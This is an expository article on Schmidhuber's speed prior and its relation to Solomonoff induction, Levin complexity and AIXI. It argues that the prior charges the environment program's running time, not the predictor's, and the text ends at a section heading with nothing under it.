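# The speed prior and whose computing time it counts: the environment's or the agent's

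## Predicting by weighing programs

The speed prior assigns a probability to each possible explanation of some data before the data come in. The computer scientist Jürgen Schmidhuber proposed it in 2000. An explanation here is a computer program that could have produced the data, and longer or slower programs get lower probability. The speed prior is a variant of an older rule, due to Ray Solomonoff, that is based only on length. Both come from algorithmic information theory, the branch of mathematics that measures how simple a thing is by the length of the shortest program that prints it.

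### Programs as hypotheses

The basic problem is sequence prediction, in which a predictor sees a string of bits, x, one bit at a time and must give probabilities for the next bit. Working with bits loses little generality because, as Leike (2016) points out in *Nonparametric General Reinforcement Learning*, anything a computer stores can be turned into a sequence of bits. For example, a year of hourly temperature readings is such a string once somebody chooses a code for it.

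A hypothesis about where the string comes from is a program that prints it. The program might simply print 01 over and over, or it might simulate the atmosphere and print the temperature at one airport. Whatever the program prints after the end of the data is its forecast.

Comparing programs requires a fixed computer to run them on, usually a monotone machine. This is an idealized computer with a one-way input tape, a one-way output tape, and work tapes on which it can move back and forth. It cannot change a bit it has printed, which suits a problem where observations arrive in order and never change. Some monotone machines are universal, meaning they can imitate any other monotone machine, given a code for that machine at the start of the input. Researchers pick one universal machine, the reference machine, and measure every program on it. *Loss Bounds and Time Complexity for Speed Priors*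 (Filan, Hutter and Leike, 2016) uses a definition in which a program p computes x if the machine prints x after reading all of p and no more. The length of p in bits is |p|.

Many data sources involve chance, but a program that reads no outside input prints the same thing every time. The monotone machine can handle chance without an extra part because its input tape has no blank symbol to mark where a program stops, which lets a program keep reading. Troiani and Murfet (2026), in *Solomonoff Induction and Singular Integrals*, distinguish deterministic programs from what they call samplers, which read their code and then keep reading the tape as a supply of random bits.

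The hypothesis "fair coin" can be represented by a code of c bits that makes the machine copy whatever follows onto the output tape. To print one particular run of n tosses, the machine needs those n bits after the code, so the whole program is c + n bits long. If every bit of length halves a program's weight, this program's weight is 2^-(c+n), which is 2^-c times 2^-n. The first factor is a fixed weight for the hypothesis, and the second is the probability that a fair coin gives this run.

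A machine can simulate a biased coin by decoding fair random input bits. To make 1 come up three times out of four, it can print 1 if the next input bit is 1 or if the next two are 01, and print 0 if the next two are 00. It then prints 1 with probability 1/2 + 1/4 = 3/4. Filan and colleagues use a general version of this method, which treats the input as a number between 0 and 1 and gives each output string an interval as wide as its probability.

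From here on, "environment program" means the code together with any random bits it reads while producing the observations. Each environment program is one hypothesis.

### The Solomonoff prior

Solomonoff published his rule in 1964, and Leonid Levin gave it a rigorous form some years later. The Solomonoff prior of a string x is

M(x) = the sum of 2^-|p| over all programs p that print x.

A program counts as printing x even if it then prints more. If we fill the input tape by tossing a fair coin, the chance that the tape begins with a particular program p is 2^-|p|, so M(x) is also the chance that the machine's output begins with x. Leike connects the definition with Ockham's razor, because short programs contribute most to the sum, and with Epicurus' advice to keep all explanations that fit, because every program that prints x contributes something.

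The predicted probability that the next bit is b, given the string x so far, is M(xb)/M(x), where xb is x followed by b.

Suppose the data so far are 010101 and only two programs print them. The alternating program is 10 bits long and prints 01 forever. The switching program is 13 bits long and prints 010101, then 1s forever. (The lengths are made up.) Their weights are 2^-10 and 2^-13, or 8/8192 and 1/8192, so M(010101) is 9/8192. Only the alternating program prints 0 next, so the prediction is 8/9 for 0 and 1/9 for 1. If the next bit is 0, the switching program drops out of the sum permanently because it no longer prints the data. If the next bit is 1, the alternating program drops out instead, even though it had eight times the weight.

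The real sum has infinitely many terms, but the arithmetic is the same, and it doesn't depend on computing time. If the alternating program ran for a million steps before outputting its sixth bit and the switching program ran for only sixty, the odds would still be eight to one.

In theory, the method predicts very well. Leike states that if some program p generates the whole infinite sequence, a predictor that always guesses the bit M makes more probable will make at most about 1.4|p| mistakes in total. If p is 10 bits long, that means at most 13 mistakes, however slowly p runs.

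The choice of reference machine is a weakness, since "short" means short on that machine. Moving to another universal machine changes M by at most a constant factor, because one can put a translator in front of each program. Sterkenburg (2026) warns in *Solomonoff induction* against relying too much on this. If one fixes a string first and then chooses the two machines, the ratio between the probabilities they give that string can be anything.

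#### Why the probabilities fall short of one

Suppose the example also includes a third, silent program, which is 12 bits long, prints 010101, and then computes forever without printing another bit. Its weight is 2/8192, so M(010101) rises to 11/8192. M(0101010) is still 8/8192 and M(0101011) is still 1/8192, so the predictions for 0 and 1 are now 8/11 and 1/11. They no longer sum to 1, because the silent program holds the other 2/11 of the weight.

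M is therefore a semimeasure, which means that it assigns the empty string at most 1 and satisfies M(x0) + M(x1) ≤ M(x). A probability measure would have equality in both places. Wyeth and Hutter (2025), in *Value Under Ignorance in Universal Artificial Intelligence*, discuss what the shortfall in probability could mean. It could be the chance that the sequence ends here, or it could be a defect of the predictor, some of whose component hypotheses have stopped producing forecasts. They know of no strong argument that the shortfall tends to match a real chance of termination. The defective programs can't be removed beforehand, because no algorithm can tell which ones they are. A common repair, Solomonoff normalization, rescales the predictions at each step so that they add up to one, which restores 8/9 and 1/9 in the example.

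#### Why nobody can compute M

One can approximate M(x) from below by running all programs in parallel and adding 2^-|p| to a running total each time a program p finishes printing x. The total never decreases, and it converges to M(x). But one cannot tell in general how far the total still is from M(x), because a program that has printed nothing for a billion steps may print x on the next one.

*On the Computability of Solomonoff Induction and Knowledge-Seeking* (Leike and Hutter, 2015) gives a short proof that no algorithm can compute M. If one could, a program could use it to build a sequence z that M predicts badly. At each step, the program would compute the probability M gives to the next bit being 1, then append a 0 to z if that probability is above one half and a 1 otherwise. M gives each appended bit a probability of at most one half, so after t bits M(z) is at most 2^-t. But the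 program has a fixed length and prints z, so M(z) can never fall below a fixed positive number, however long z gets. These two bounds contradict each other for large t, so the algorithm cannot exist.

M(xb)/M(x) can still be computed in the limit. A procedure can produce successive estimates that converge to the right value, but it doesn't indicate when they are close. The speed prior is appealing partly because penalizing long running times makes the sum computable.

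### From predicting to acting

Unlike the predictor described so far, which only observes, an agent takes actions that affect what it observes next. The usual model proceeds in rounds. In round t, the agent takes an action a_t, and the environment returns a percept e_t, which consists of an observation and a numerical reward.

Marcus Hutter's *A Theory of Universal Artificial Intelligence based on Algorithmic Complexity* (2000) models the agent and the environment as two machines that share two tapes. The agent writes its actions on one tape, which the environment reads, and the environment writes percepts on the other, which the agent reads. Leike calls this the dualistic model, in which the agent is distinct from the environment, affects it only through actions, and is affected by it only through percepts. Wyeth and Hutter (2025), in *Formalizing Embeddedness Failures in Universal Artificial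 Intelligence*, mention the common comparison of the agent to a person playing a video game, who watches the screen, presses buttons, and has no reason to think that the game is simulating the player.

In the dualist set-up, an environment program p receives actions and prints percepts. It reads actions only up to a_t before it prints e_t, so no percept can depend on the agent's later actions. The actions are input to p, so they add nothing to |p|, and p does not have to compute them. As before, each program has weight 2^-|p|, and one adds up the weights of every p that prints the percepts so far when it receives the actions so far.

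In the simplest environment in Wyeth and Hutter's paper on embeddedness, the action is one bit, there is nothing to observe, and the reward equals the action. The environment program only has to copy the bit, which takes the same few steps whether the agent chose it by tossing a coin or spent a year on a proof first.

Hutter's AIXI is the standard example of an agent built this way. It keeps every environment program that fits the history, weighted by 2^-|p|. For each available action, it works out which percepts those programs would return, what it would do next, and so on up to some horizon. It then takes the action with the highest expected total reward, assuming that its later choices will also be the best available. *From AGI to ASI* (2026) explains that AIXI is optimal in the sense that no other agent has a higher expected reward averaged over all computable environments using the Solomonoff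 prior, though another agent may well do better in any single environment.

AIXI inherits M's computability problems and adds others. *One Decade of Universal Artificial Intelligence* (2012) describes AIXI as more a theory or formal definition than an algorithm, and says it is computable in the limit. Leike later proved that exact AIXI is not computable even in the limit, although agents that come within any chosen margin of the best expected reward are computable in the limit.

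The dualist model fits a chess or Go program well, but it fits a robot less well because the robot's processor is part of the world it acts in. Leike notes this problem but keeps the dualist model, and most of the theory behind the speed prior is also dualist.

### Two running times

Two quite different computations are now in play, and each takes time.

The environment's running time, t(p, x), is the number of steps that program p takes on the reference machine to print the data x, counting from the start of its run. Each hypothesis has its own running time. For an agent that acts, x is the percepts so far, and p reads the agent's actions as it runs.

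The predictor's running time is the number of steps that the agent or predictor spends on working out its own prediction or action.

How long a storm takes to cross an ocean doesn't depend on how long a forecaster's computer takes to work out where it will be tomorrow. The comparison is loose in one respect, because t(p, x) counts steps of computation, not hours of weather. For the same three days of readings, t(p, x) would be small for a program that used a crude shortcut and enormous for one that tracked every parcel of air.

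Either the environment or the predictor can need far more computing time than the other. The alternating program can print each new bit in a few steps, but a predictor that had to compute the exact value of M would never finish its first forecast. An environment program may also take a billion steps to produce each reading, while a forecaster just repeats yesterday's.

The speed prior makes a program less probable the more computing time it takes, whereas the Solomonoff prior ignores the running times of both the environment and the agent. When an agent predicts with the speed prior, does the environment's running time count against a hypothesis, or the agent's own? Does the answer change if the environment program also has to compute the agent's thinking?

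## How the speed prior charges a program for its running time

The speed prior penalizes a hypothesis for the environment's running time. Its two main versions are S_Fast, Schmidhuber's original, and S_Kt, a variant that Filan and colleagues proposed in 2016. Both are based on a measure by Leonid Levin that combines a program's length and running time into one number.

### Levin complexity

Length comes in bits and running time in steps, so a rule that uses both needs an exchange rate. Levin's rate makes one bit of length equal to one doubling of running time. The cost of printing x with program p is then

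|p| + log2 t(p, x),

and the Levin complexity of x, Kt(x), is the lowest such cost among all programs that print x.

Suppose two programs print the same data x. Program A is 20 bits long and takes 2^10 (1,024) steps. Program B is 15 bits long and takes 2^20 steps, a little over a million. Adding each program's length to the base-2 logarithm of its running time gives 20 + 10 = 30 for A and 15 + 20 = 35 for B, so A has the lower total although it is longer. If no other program has a total below 30, Kt(x) is 30.

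The logarithm comes from searching through programs. Levin's universal search runs all programs side by side and, as *Algorithmic Information Theory* explains, gives each program p a fraction 2^-|p| of the total time. If p needs t steps, the search takes about t times 2^|p| steps to finish running it. The base-2 logarithm of that number is |p| + log2 t, so Kt(x) is the logarithm of the time the search takes to reach x. *Randomness Conservation Inequalities; Information and Independence in Mathematical Theories* (Levin, 1984) uses natural logarithms and gives an algorithm that lists all objects of complexity n in time e^n.

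Another way to account for running time is to set a time limit and look for the shortest program that prints the data within it. *Learning, Compression, and Meta-Complexity* (2026) contrasts this approach, which requires choosing the limit beforehand, with Levin's measure, which weighs length and time together. B would not count with a limit of a million steps, but it would beat A with a limit of two million.

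### FAST and GUESS

Schmidhuber's *Algorithmic Theories of Everything* (2000) adapts Levin's search into a procedure called FAST. Levin's search checks whether each program's output solves a given problem, whereas FAST prints the outputs without checking them.

FAST works in phases. In phase i, it takes every program p of length at most i and runs it from the beginning for 2^(i-|p|) steps. The first four phases look like this:

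| Program length | Number of bit strings | Steps each in phase 1 | Phase 2 | Phase 3 | Phase 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 bit | 2 | 1 | 2 | 4 | 8 |
| 2 bits | 4 | – | 1 | 2 | 4 |
| 3 bits | 8 | – | – | 1 | 2 |
| 4 bits | 16 | – | – | – | 1 |

In phase i, the strings of each length get 2^i steps in total, because each extra bit doubles the number of strings and halves the steps for each. Filan and colleagues therefore count i times 2^i steps for the whole phase, or 64 steps for phase 4. Starting over in each phase wastes little, since all the earlier phases together take fewer steps than the current one.

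Program p prints x in phase i if t(p, x) is at most 2^(i-|p|). Taking logarithms turns this condition into |p| + log2 t(p, x) ≤ i. So a program first prints x in the phase whose number is its Levin cost, rounded up to a whole number. Program A first prints x in phase 30 and program B in phase 35, and both print it again in every later phase.

To get probabilities out of the phases, Schmidhuber introduced a postulate. Take all the data that the most efficient method of computing everything cannot produce within time t. Their total prior probability should be inversely proportional to t. (His reason is that whatever computes the data probably has limited resources.) Doubling the time should then halve the probability that remains. Each phase of FAST takes roughly twice as long as the one before, so he gave phase i the weight 2^-i:

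S_Fast(x) = the sum over i = 1, 2, 3, … of 2^-i × S_i(x),

where S_i(x) is the sum of 2^-|p| over all programs p that print x in phase i.

Schmidhuber also described a way to draw data at random from this distribution, an algorithm called GUESS:

1. Toss a fair coin until it comes up heads. If that takes i tosses, set a budget of 2^i steps.
2. Run the reference machine one step at a time. Whenever it asks for a new input bit, toss the coin to choose the bit, and cut the budget in half.
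3. Stop once the number of steps taken exceeds the budget.

S_Fast(x) is the probability that the output begins with x. Suppose the first heads comes on the sixth toss, which has probability 1/64. The budget is then 64 steps. If the machine then reads three input bits, the budget falls to 8 steps, and those particular bits have probability 1/8. In phase 6, FAST likewise gives a three-bit program 2^(6-3) = 8 steps, and the program's term in the sum is 2^-6 × 2^-3. Each input bit halves the budget, which divides the remaining time equally between the programs that continue with a 0 and those that continue with a 1.

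In *The New AI* (2003), Schmidhuber gives a second version of GUESS, in which the budget starts at one step and can grow during the run instead of being fixed at the start. Each time the machine exceeds the budget, a coin toss determines whether the run ends or the budget doubles, so running twice as long takes one more favorable toss. A new input bit still halves the budget.

### Two formulas

Filan and colleagues showed that one can write S_Fast without mentioning phases. Suppose p first prints x in phase i. It contributes 2^-i × 2^-|p| in that phase, half as much in the next, a quarter as much in the one after, and so on, which adds up to 2 × 2^-i × 2^-|p|. Since i is |p| + log2 t(p, x) rounded up, 2^-i lies between one half and one times 2^-|p|/t(p, x). The total contribution of p is therefore between one and two times 2^(-2|p|)/t(p, x). Up to a constant factor,

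S_Fast(x) = the sum of 2^(-2|p|) / t(p, x) over all programs p that print x.

Their own version is simpler:

S_Kt(x) = the sum of 2^-|p| / t(p, x) over all programs p that print x.

This speed prior is the Solomonoff prior M with each program's weight divided by its running time, so a program's weight becomes 2 to the power of minus its Levin cost. Like M, both speed priors are semimeasures, so the probabilities they give the two possible next bits can add up to less than one.

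The three rules give different verdicts on programs A and B:

| Rule | Weight of A (20 bits, 2^10 steps) | Weight of B (15 bits, 2^20 steps) | Odds |
|---|---|---|---|
| M | 2^-20 | 2^-15 | 32 to 1 for B |
| S_Kt | 2^-30 | 2^-35 | 32 to 1 for A |
| S_Fast | 2^-50 | 2^-50 | about even |

Suppose A prints 0 next and B prints 1, each within a few extra steps, and no other program fits the data. Then M gives 0 a probability of 1/33, or 3%, while S_Kt gives it 97% and S_Fast about half.

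Program B is 5 bits shorter than program A, but its running time is 10 doublings longer. Under S_Kt, one bit offsets one doubling, so A has 2^5 times the weight of B. Under S_Fast, one bit offsets two doublings, so the two programs have equal weight. Under M, no amount of extra running time could outweigh even one bit.

S_Fast has this different exchange rate because it penalizes length twice. A longer program gets fewer steps in each phase, so it first succeeds in a later phase, which has a lower weight. Within that phase, its weight is 2^-|p|, which also falls with length. Herrmann and Schmidhuber (2026), in *Interestingness as an Inductive Heuristic for Future Compression Progress*, describe a monkey at a keyboard that must type a maximum running time and then the program. A longer program means more typing in both parts, because the maximum running time has to cover the program's length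 as well as its steps. In the second version of GUESS, each program bit has to come up right, and then another lucky toss is needed to regain the half of the budget that reading the bit used up.

S_Kt applies only one of these penalties. Filan and colleagues showed that, up to a constant factor, S_Kt(x) is the sum over all phases i of 2^-i times the number of programs that print x in phase i, so long and short programs count equally within a phase.

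S_Fast counts program length twice, which matters most when the data involve chance, because an environment program includes the random bits it reads. For a fair coin, each toss adds one bit to the program. Under S_Kt, that bit halves the program's weight, matching the toss's probability of one half, so the weight follows the true probability except for the effect of the slowly growing running time. Under S_Fast, each toss divides the weight by four. After 100 tosses, the true probability of the sequence is 2^-100, but S_Fast multiplies the program's weight by 2^-200.

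The known guarantees for the two priors also differ. Filan and colleagues considered sources whose probabilities a program can estimate in polynomial time, meaning that the number of steps is at most some fixed power of the length of the data. They proved that, over n predictions from such a source, the expected loss of a predictor using S_Kt exceeds that of a predictor who knows the true probabilities by at most the order of √(n log n). For S_Fast, they could only prove a guarantee for deterministic sequences, where the number of errors grows at most like log n. They suspect that the S_Kt result is false for S_Fast, but left the question open.

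### A cap on data that take long to compute

In 2003 Schmidhuber worded his postulate slightly differently, requiring that the data that no method can compute within time t have a total probability *at most* inversely proportional to t. Filan and colleagues prove in a few lines that S_Kt satisfies this, since all the data that need more than t steps have a total probability of at most 1/t.

A string is hard if no program prints it in t steps or fewer, and easy otherwise. Any continuation of a hard string is also hard, because a program has to print the beginning before it can print the rest. The probability of all hard data is therefore the sum of S_Kt over the minimal hard strings, which are those whose shorter beginnings are all easy. For example, if 011 is easy and 0110 is hard, then 0110 is minimal. Its probability already includes that of every string that starts with 0110, so adding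 those strings separately would count them twice.

Every program that prints a minimal hard string takes more than t steps, so its weight, 2^-|p|/t(p, x), is less than 2^-|p|/t. The sum of these weights is therefore at most 1/t times the sum of 2^-|p| over the same programs.

This last sum is at most 1 because none of the programs in it is the beginning of another. If one were, the machine would print the shorter program's string before reading the rest of the longer program, but no minimal hard string can begin with a different one. An input tape filled by coin tosses can therefore begin with at most one of these programs. The chance that it begins with p is 2^-|p|, so these chances add up to at most 1 (the Kraft inequality). The hard data therefore have a total probability of at most 1/t.

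For instance, if t = 2^20, all the data that take more than about a million steps to compute have a combined probability of less than one in a million. M has no such cap. B would contribute 2^-15 to M(x) even if it ran for 2^1000 steps.

Schmidhuber applied the idea to the entire history of the universe, which he treated as the output of a program. By his reckoning, the universe has at most a 1 in 1,024 chance of lasting 1,024 times its present age, and the same rule holds for every other power of two.

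### Why slow programs fade

Suppose some program prints the first n bits of the sequence within f(n) steps, for every n, and let g(n) grow faster than f(n), so that f(n)/g(n) goes to zero. Schmidhuber proved for S_Fast, and Filan and colleagues for S_Kt, that the share of the speed prior's weight held by programs needing at least g(n) steps becomes negligible as n grows.

For S_Kt, the argument compares two numbers. The slow programs together weigh at most 1/g(n), since each has its weight divided by at least g(n) and, by the Kraft inequality, the undivided weights add up to at most 1. The fast programs together weigh at least as much as q alone, which is at least 2^-|q|/f(n). The ratio of slow to fast is then at most

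2^|q| × f(n)/g(n),

which goes to zero as n grows because 2^|q| is a fixed number.

If q is 20 bits long and takes 10n steps to print n bits, programs that take n² steps or more have at most about 10 million/n times the weight of the fast ones. This bound is uninformative until n reaches about 10 million, and it falls to about one thousandth at 10 billion bits.

The result is about rates of growth. A program that always takes a thousand times as many steps as q has a constant thousandfold penalty relative to q, so it can still have more weight than q if it is short enough.

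The result also depends on q continuing to match the data. If the environment takes n² steps to produce n bits, there may be no short, fast program that prints the whole sequence. A program that contains a copy of the data is always available and fast, but it gets longer with each new bit. For 100 bits, the copy adds about 100 bits to the Levin cost, whereas a running time of 100² = 10,000 steps adds only about 13, so the slow program can easily have the lower Levin cost. If its running time instead doubles with every bit of data, printing 100 bits takes 2^100 steps, which also adds 100 to the cost, and the slow program has no advantage over a copy.

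### What t(p, x) counts

Because t(p, x) counts from the start of the program's run, it is the total time, not the time spent on the latest bit or the average time per bit.

Penalizing running time can shift the odds between two programs even when they make the same predictions. Suppose two programs of equal length print the same data. The first spends a million steps on preparation and then prints a bit at every step, while the second needs no preparation but takes 100 steps per bit. After 10 bits, they have run for 1,000,010 and 1,000 steps, so both speed priors give the second program about 1,000 times as much weight as the first. After 10,000 bits, the two are nearly level. After a million bits, they have run for 2 million and 100 million steps, and the first program has 50 times as much weight as the second. Under M, the odds would have stayed at 1 to 1 throughout, because neither program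 ever made a wrong prediction.

Every step a program runs counts toward its running time, including steps whose results never appear in the data. If a program simulates an entire atmosphere to print the temperature at one airport, every step of the simulation counts.

The speed prior measures running time in steps of the reference machine, not in seconds. Schmidhuber notes that a program may need many steps to advance a simulated universe by one tick of that universe's clock. The number of steps also depends on the reference machine. *Theory and Applications of Probabilistic Kolmogorov Complexity* (2022) describes universal machines that can imitate t steps of any other machine in about a constant times t log t steps. Changing the reference machine changes M by at most a constant factor, but it can change a speed prior by more, because the factor of log t grows with the running time.

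The running time t(p, x) counts only p's own steps. Suppose a forecaster finds programs A and B by running FAST through phase 35. By Filan and colleagues' count, this takes more than two trillion steps, nearly all spent on other programs. A's running time in the formula is still 1,024 steps, and its weight under S_Kt is still 2^-30.

Both formulas depend on the data x, the program length |p|, the running time t(p, x) and the reference machine, but not on the predictor. A forecaster who switches to a computer a thousand times faster therefore gets the same probabilities, only sooner. Similarly, if p receives an agent's actions as input, t(p, x) includes the steps p takes to read and respond to each action, but not the steps the agent took to choose it, because p did not carry those out.

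## Why the charge falls on the environment program

Neither formula contains the predictor's running time. One reason is formal, because a charge for that time would normally cancel out of the predictions. The other reasons are about the world. Schmidhuber argued that universes that take long to compute are rare, and Filan and colleagues showed that a speed prior suits data from fast sources.

### A cost that all hypotheses share

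The formal argument is derived from the definitions, not taken from Schmidhuber or from Filan and colleagues. Its first premise is that a prior only sets the relative weights of hypotheses. If one program has 32 times the weight of another, the forecast is the same whether the weights are 32 and 1 or 32 millionths and 1 millionth.

The second premise is that a predictor using the full mixture, the weighted sum over all environment programs, does the same work whichever program is producing the data. It has to run both fast and slow programs because the right one is unknown. The number of steps this takes, C, is a property of the whole calculation, so individual hypotheses don't have their own values of C.

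Now suppose we charge for the predictor's time anyway, by dividing every program's weight by C. The odds of the next bit being 0 rather than 1 become

(S_Kt(x0)/C) / (S_Kt(x1)/C) = S_Kt(x0) / S_Kt(x1),

which are the odds without the charge. The same line works for S_Fast and for M. In the earlier example, S_Kt favored program A (20 bits, 1,024 steps) over program B (15 bits, about a million steps) by 32 to 1. Dividing both weights by a few trillion leaves those odds unchanged. Dividing by t(p, x) does change the odds, because A and B have different running times.

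The second premise is weaker. The full mixture has infinitely many terms, so nobody can finish computing it, and C has no finite value. A real predictor computes an approximation. If it runs the same number of phases of FAST for any data, C is finite and still cancels.

In the method that Filan and colleagues use to approximate S_Fast, by contrast, the number of phases depends on the string. After k phases, the missing contributions add up to at most 2^-k. To find all but a small share ε of S_Fast(x), the method can stop once 2^-k is at most ε times S_Fast(x), so an improbable string takes more phases than a probable one. If x1 is 32 times less probable than x0, a predictor that approximates the two separately needs five more phases for x1, or slightly more than 32 times as many steps. Dividing each probability by the time spent on it would raise the odds in favor of x0 from 32:1 to more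 than 1,000:1.

So a penalty for the predictor's computing time doesn't always cancel. But in this case it would penalize x1 a second time for its low probability, which was the only reason x1 took longer.

### Predictors that stop early

The cancellation also fails for a predictor that runs only some of the programs. Suppose again that A prints 0 next and B prints 1. A forecaster runs FAST, stops after some phase, and uses whatever programs have printed a next bit by then. The forecast depends on where the forecaster stops:

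| Last phase | Forecaster's total steps | Probability of 0 with M's weights | Probability of 0 with S_Kt's weights |
|---|---|---|---|
| 29 | 30 billion | no forecast | no forecast |
| 32 | 270 billion | 100% | 100% |
| 36 | 4.8 trillion | 3% | 97% |

After phase 32, the forecaster has found A but not B. A forecaster who uses M's weights and stops there will predict 0 with certainty, as if M had a severe penalty for slow programs. M has no such penalty, and the forecast reverses once the forecaster has enough computing time to finish phase 36. With S_Kt's weights, the same extra computing changes the forecast by only three percentage points.

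One source of confusion about whose time counts is that a predictor that learns what p prints by running p must itself spend about t(p, x) steps. A slow environment program therefore also uses more of the predictor's own computing budget. But the division by t(p, x) is part of the prior and doesn't depend on that budget, which changes with the predictor's hardware.

*Efficient Induction*, a post on the forum LessWrong, considers whether the predictor's limits could justify a prior that favors fast hypotheses. The post's reasoning is that nobody can make predictions from a hypothesis that is too slow to run, so one might as well throw it out. This supports a cut-off rather than a penalty that grows gradually with running time. With a limit of a million steps, a program that needs 999,999 steps keeps its full weight and one that needs 1,000,001 gets none. Because a bigger universe takes longer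 to compute, such a limit also in effect caps the size of the universe. The post's only support for a gradual penalty is the observation that such a preference has worked well so far for screening physical theories.

A gradual penalty therefore needs some other support, and for Schmidhuber it came from a view about how universes get computed.

### The Great Programmer

If our universe is a random draw from a prior, something has to supply the random bits. Schmidhuber found this unsatisfactory, because a random string by definition has no compact explanation. Running every possible program avoids the problem, since it requires no randomness and only a short program to manage the work. But running programs takes time, and he argued that anyone who brings in explicit computations has to accept their time limits.

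Schmidhuber imagined a "Great Programmer" whose computer may be more powerful than any our universe permits, but still cannot compute anything uncomputable. If this programmer wants to simulate all universes, FAST is the sensible choice, because it computes each universe as quickly as that universe's fastest program, up to a constant factor.

An observer in one of these universes can infer that the Great Programmer had enough resources to compute at least one universe containing her. She cannot tell which phase FAST has reached, or whether she is an accidental by-product of a search for something else. Schmidhuber thought it reasonable for her to assume that the programmer is less likely to use a large amount of computing than a small one. The postulate behind S_Fast makes this probability fall in inverse proportion to the computing needed.

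The steps in this argument are the ones the Great Programmer's computer takes to run a universe. In the dualist set-up, the observer thinks outside the computed world, so the time she spends on a forecast doesn't affect how rare her universe is.

The Great Programmer could also live in somebody else's simulation. Schmidhuber points out that an observer might build a machine and run FAST on it. If the first n time steps of her universe take on the order of n steps to compute, her simulations are slower than the originals by only a constant factor.

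In a lecture published as Serious Science's *Speed Prior*, Schmidhuber gives an everyday version of the argument. Most of the data on a person's computer took a few microseconds to compute, some took seconds, a few files took hours, and very few took days. This is good evidence that data that take longer to compute are rarer when somebody has to wait for them. But a skeptic would dispute that anything similar holds for universes, and this evidence doesn't settle that question.

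Even if one accepts the story, a limited budget makes slow universes rarer without determining how much rarer. Dividing by the square of the running time would give A about 33,000 times the weight of B, while dividing by the square root would give them equal weight. Schmidhuber presents the simple inverse as a natural assumption without deriving it from the programmer's situation.

The argument depends less on the programmer's method. The lecture allows for a less efficient way of computing our universe, as long as S_Fast dominates the resulting prior, meaning that S_Fast gives every string at least some fixed fraction of the probability that prior gives it.

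Wei Dai, who created the mailing list on which Schmidhuber discussed these ideas, proposed a different reading of the weights. Hal Finney's *Re: my current position* (2002) quotes him as holding that the fast and slow universes both exist and that our actions affect both. On this reading, someone who adopts the speed prior cares little about the slow ones. Finney objected that which prior is right seemed to be an empirical question. On Dai's reading there is no fact about how common slow universes are, so the Great Programmer's budget can't justify the penalty. The penalty still applies to the universe's running time, because the weights express how much the person cares about each universe.

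### Sources that are quick to compute

One can also defend the speed prior without any view about who computes the universe. Suppose the data come from a source that takes n³ steps to produce n bits. After a million bits, the running time is 10^18 steps, so S_Kt divides the weight of the true program by about 2^60, the same penalty as for a program 60 bits longer. This penalty is very small when spread over a million predictions.

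Filan and colleagues base their guarantee for S_Kt on this fact. For any source that meets the guarantee's polynomial-time condition, S_Kt gives each string at least its true probability divided by a polynomial in the string's length and the logarithm of that probability. The logarithm of a polynomial grows slowly, so the predictor's disadvantage relative to someone who knows the source also grows slowly.

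The condition in the guarantee applies to the source. It doesn't limit how long the predictor may take to compute S_Kt, so a predictor that took a thousand times as long would have the same guarantee.

Filan and colleagues compare their approach with a method that Vovk proposed in 1989, which is also meant for sources that are easy to compute. In Vovk's method, the user must choose two limits beforehand, one on the source's running time and one on how many bits of its program it reads. If the running-time limit is n² and the source takes n³ steps, the method's guarantee doesn't cover it. S_Kt covers sources with either running time, and the user doesn't have to guess a limit.

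The guarantee implies that S_Kt, which is computable while M is not, predicts fast sources almost as well as M does. It doesn't imply that S_Kt predicts better, because M can learn the same fast sources and many slow ones as well. The guarantee is therefore a weaker argument for penalizing running time than it may seem. Expecting better predictions from S_Kt requires a reason to think that the sources we meet tend to be fast.

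*Efficient Induction* discusses one such reason. Computer scientists often assume the extended Church–Turing thesis, which says that a classical computer could simulate any physical process in polynomial time. Physics also seems to be local, so updating the world by one step should take a number of logical operations roughly proportional to the world's size. But the post adds that the thesis is almost certainly false, because the world is quantum mechanical, and that it becomes plausible again if quantum circuits replace ordinary ones. Whether a source is fast therefore depends partly on the kind of computer that runs it.

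### A computer that copies itself

Schmidhuber expected the choice of machine to matter little. In his 2000 paper, he remarks that if a programmer samples our universe using GUESS on some machine, the true distribution does not differ essentially from the one we would estimate using our own machine. In December 2000, a correspondent on the mailing list challenged this. Schmidhuber's archived reply quotes the objection without naming its writer, who was probably Wei Dai, since Dai had questioned him about the same paper the day before.

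The correspondent noted that some strings are much faster to compute on a quantum computer than on a classical one, so the speed prior should depend heavily on the model of computation. He then described a more extreme machine that has one instruction for duplicating itself and another for joining the copies' outputs. The two copies run different programs in parallel, and each can duplicate itself again.

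On such a machine, one can replace FAST with a procedure the correspondent called FASTER. In phase i, FASTER runs every program of up to 2^i bits for 2^i steps. In phase 5, for example, it runs every program of up to 32 bits for 32 steps each. There are more than eight billion such programs, so an ordinary computer would need about 275 billion steps. The self-duplicating machine copies itself whenever a program reads another bit, and finishes the phase in 32 units of time.

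The correspondent argued that a speed prior based on FASTER would also satisfy Schmidhuber's postulate if the Great Programmer had this kind of machine. But this prior would favor different universes. Within a phase, FAST gives longer programs fewer steps, whereas FASTER gives every program the same number. A program of any length therefore first prints x in phase log2 t(p, x), rounded up. If phase i has weight 2^-i as before, the program's total contribution is between one and two times 2^-|p|/t(p, x). Up to a constant factor, the resulting prior is S_Kt, which Filan and colleagues proposed 16 years later for other reasons.

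Schmidhuber replied that FAST, unlike the proposed alternative, is optimal in the sense that it computes each bit of every universe as quickly as that universe's fastest program, up to a constant factor. He compared the self-duplicating machine to an infinitely accelerating computer the list had discussed earlier. His paper did not assume machines more powerful than general Turing machines, and he saw nothing in quantum physics that required them. Duplicating forever would lead to uncountable sets, which he rejected because they make the explanation of the world more complicated than necessary.

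The reply is a fair answer to a machine that duplicates itself forever, but it doesn't address the main point, which was about speed. In any finite time, neither a self-duplicating machine nor a quantum computer computes anything that an ordinary computer couldn't compute eventually. They only take fewer units of time, and the speed prior is sensitive to that difference.

Schmidhuber's remark about different machines is reasonable for ordinary sequential computers, which can simulate one another with a modest slowdown. It fails when the slowdown is exponential. Suppose a source takes n² steps to produce n bits on a quantum reference machine and 2^n steps on a classical one. For 100 bits of data, the charge for running time is about 13 bits on the quantum machine and 100 bits on the classical one. The charge falls on the environment program in both cases, but on the classical machine it is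 large enough to rule out hypotheses that would be plausible on the quantum one.

The Great Programmer argument can't determine which machine to use, because nobody inside a universe knows what hardware it runs on. Schmidhuber chose a classical machine on grounds of simplicity, and that choice has consequences that physicists can check.

### Is apparent randomness computed?

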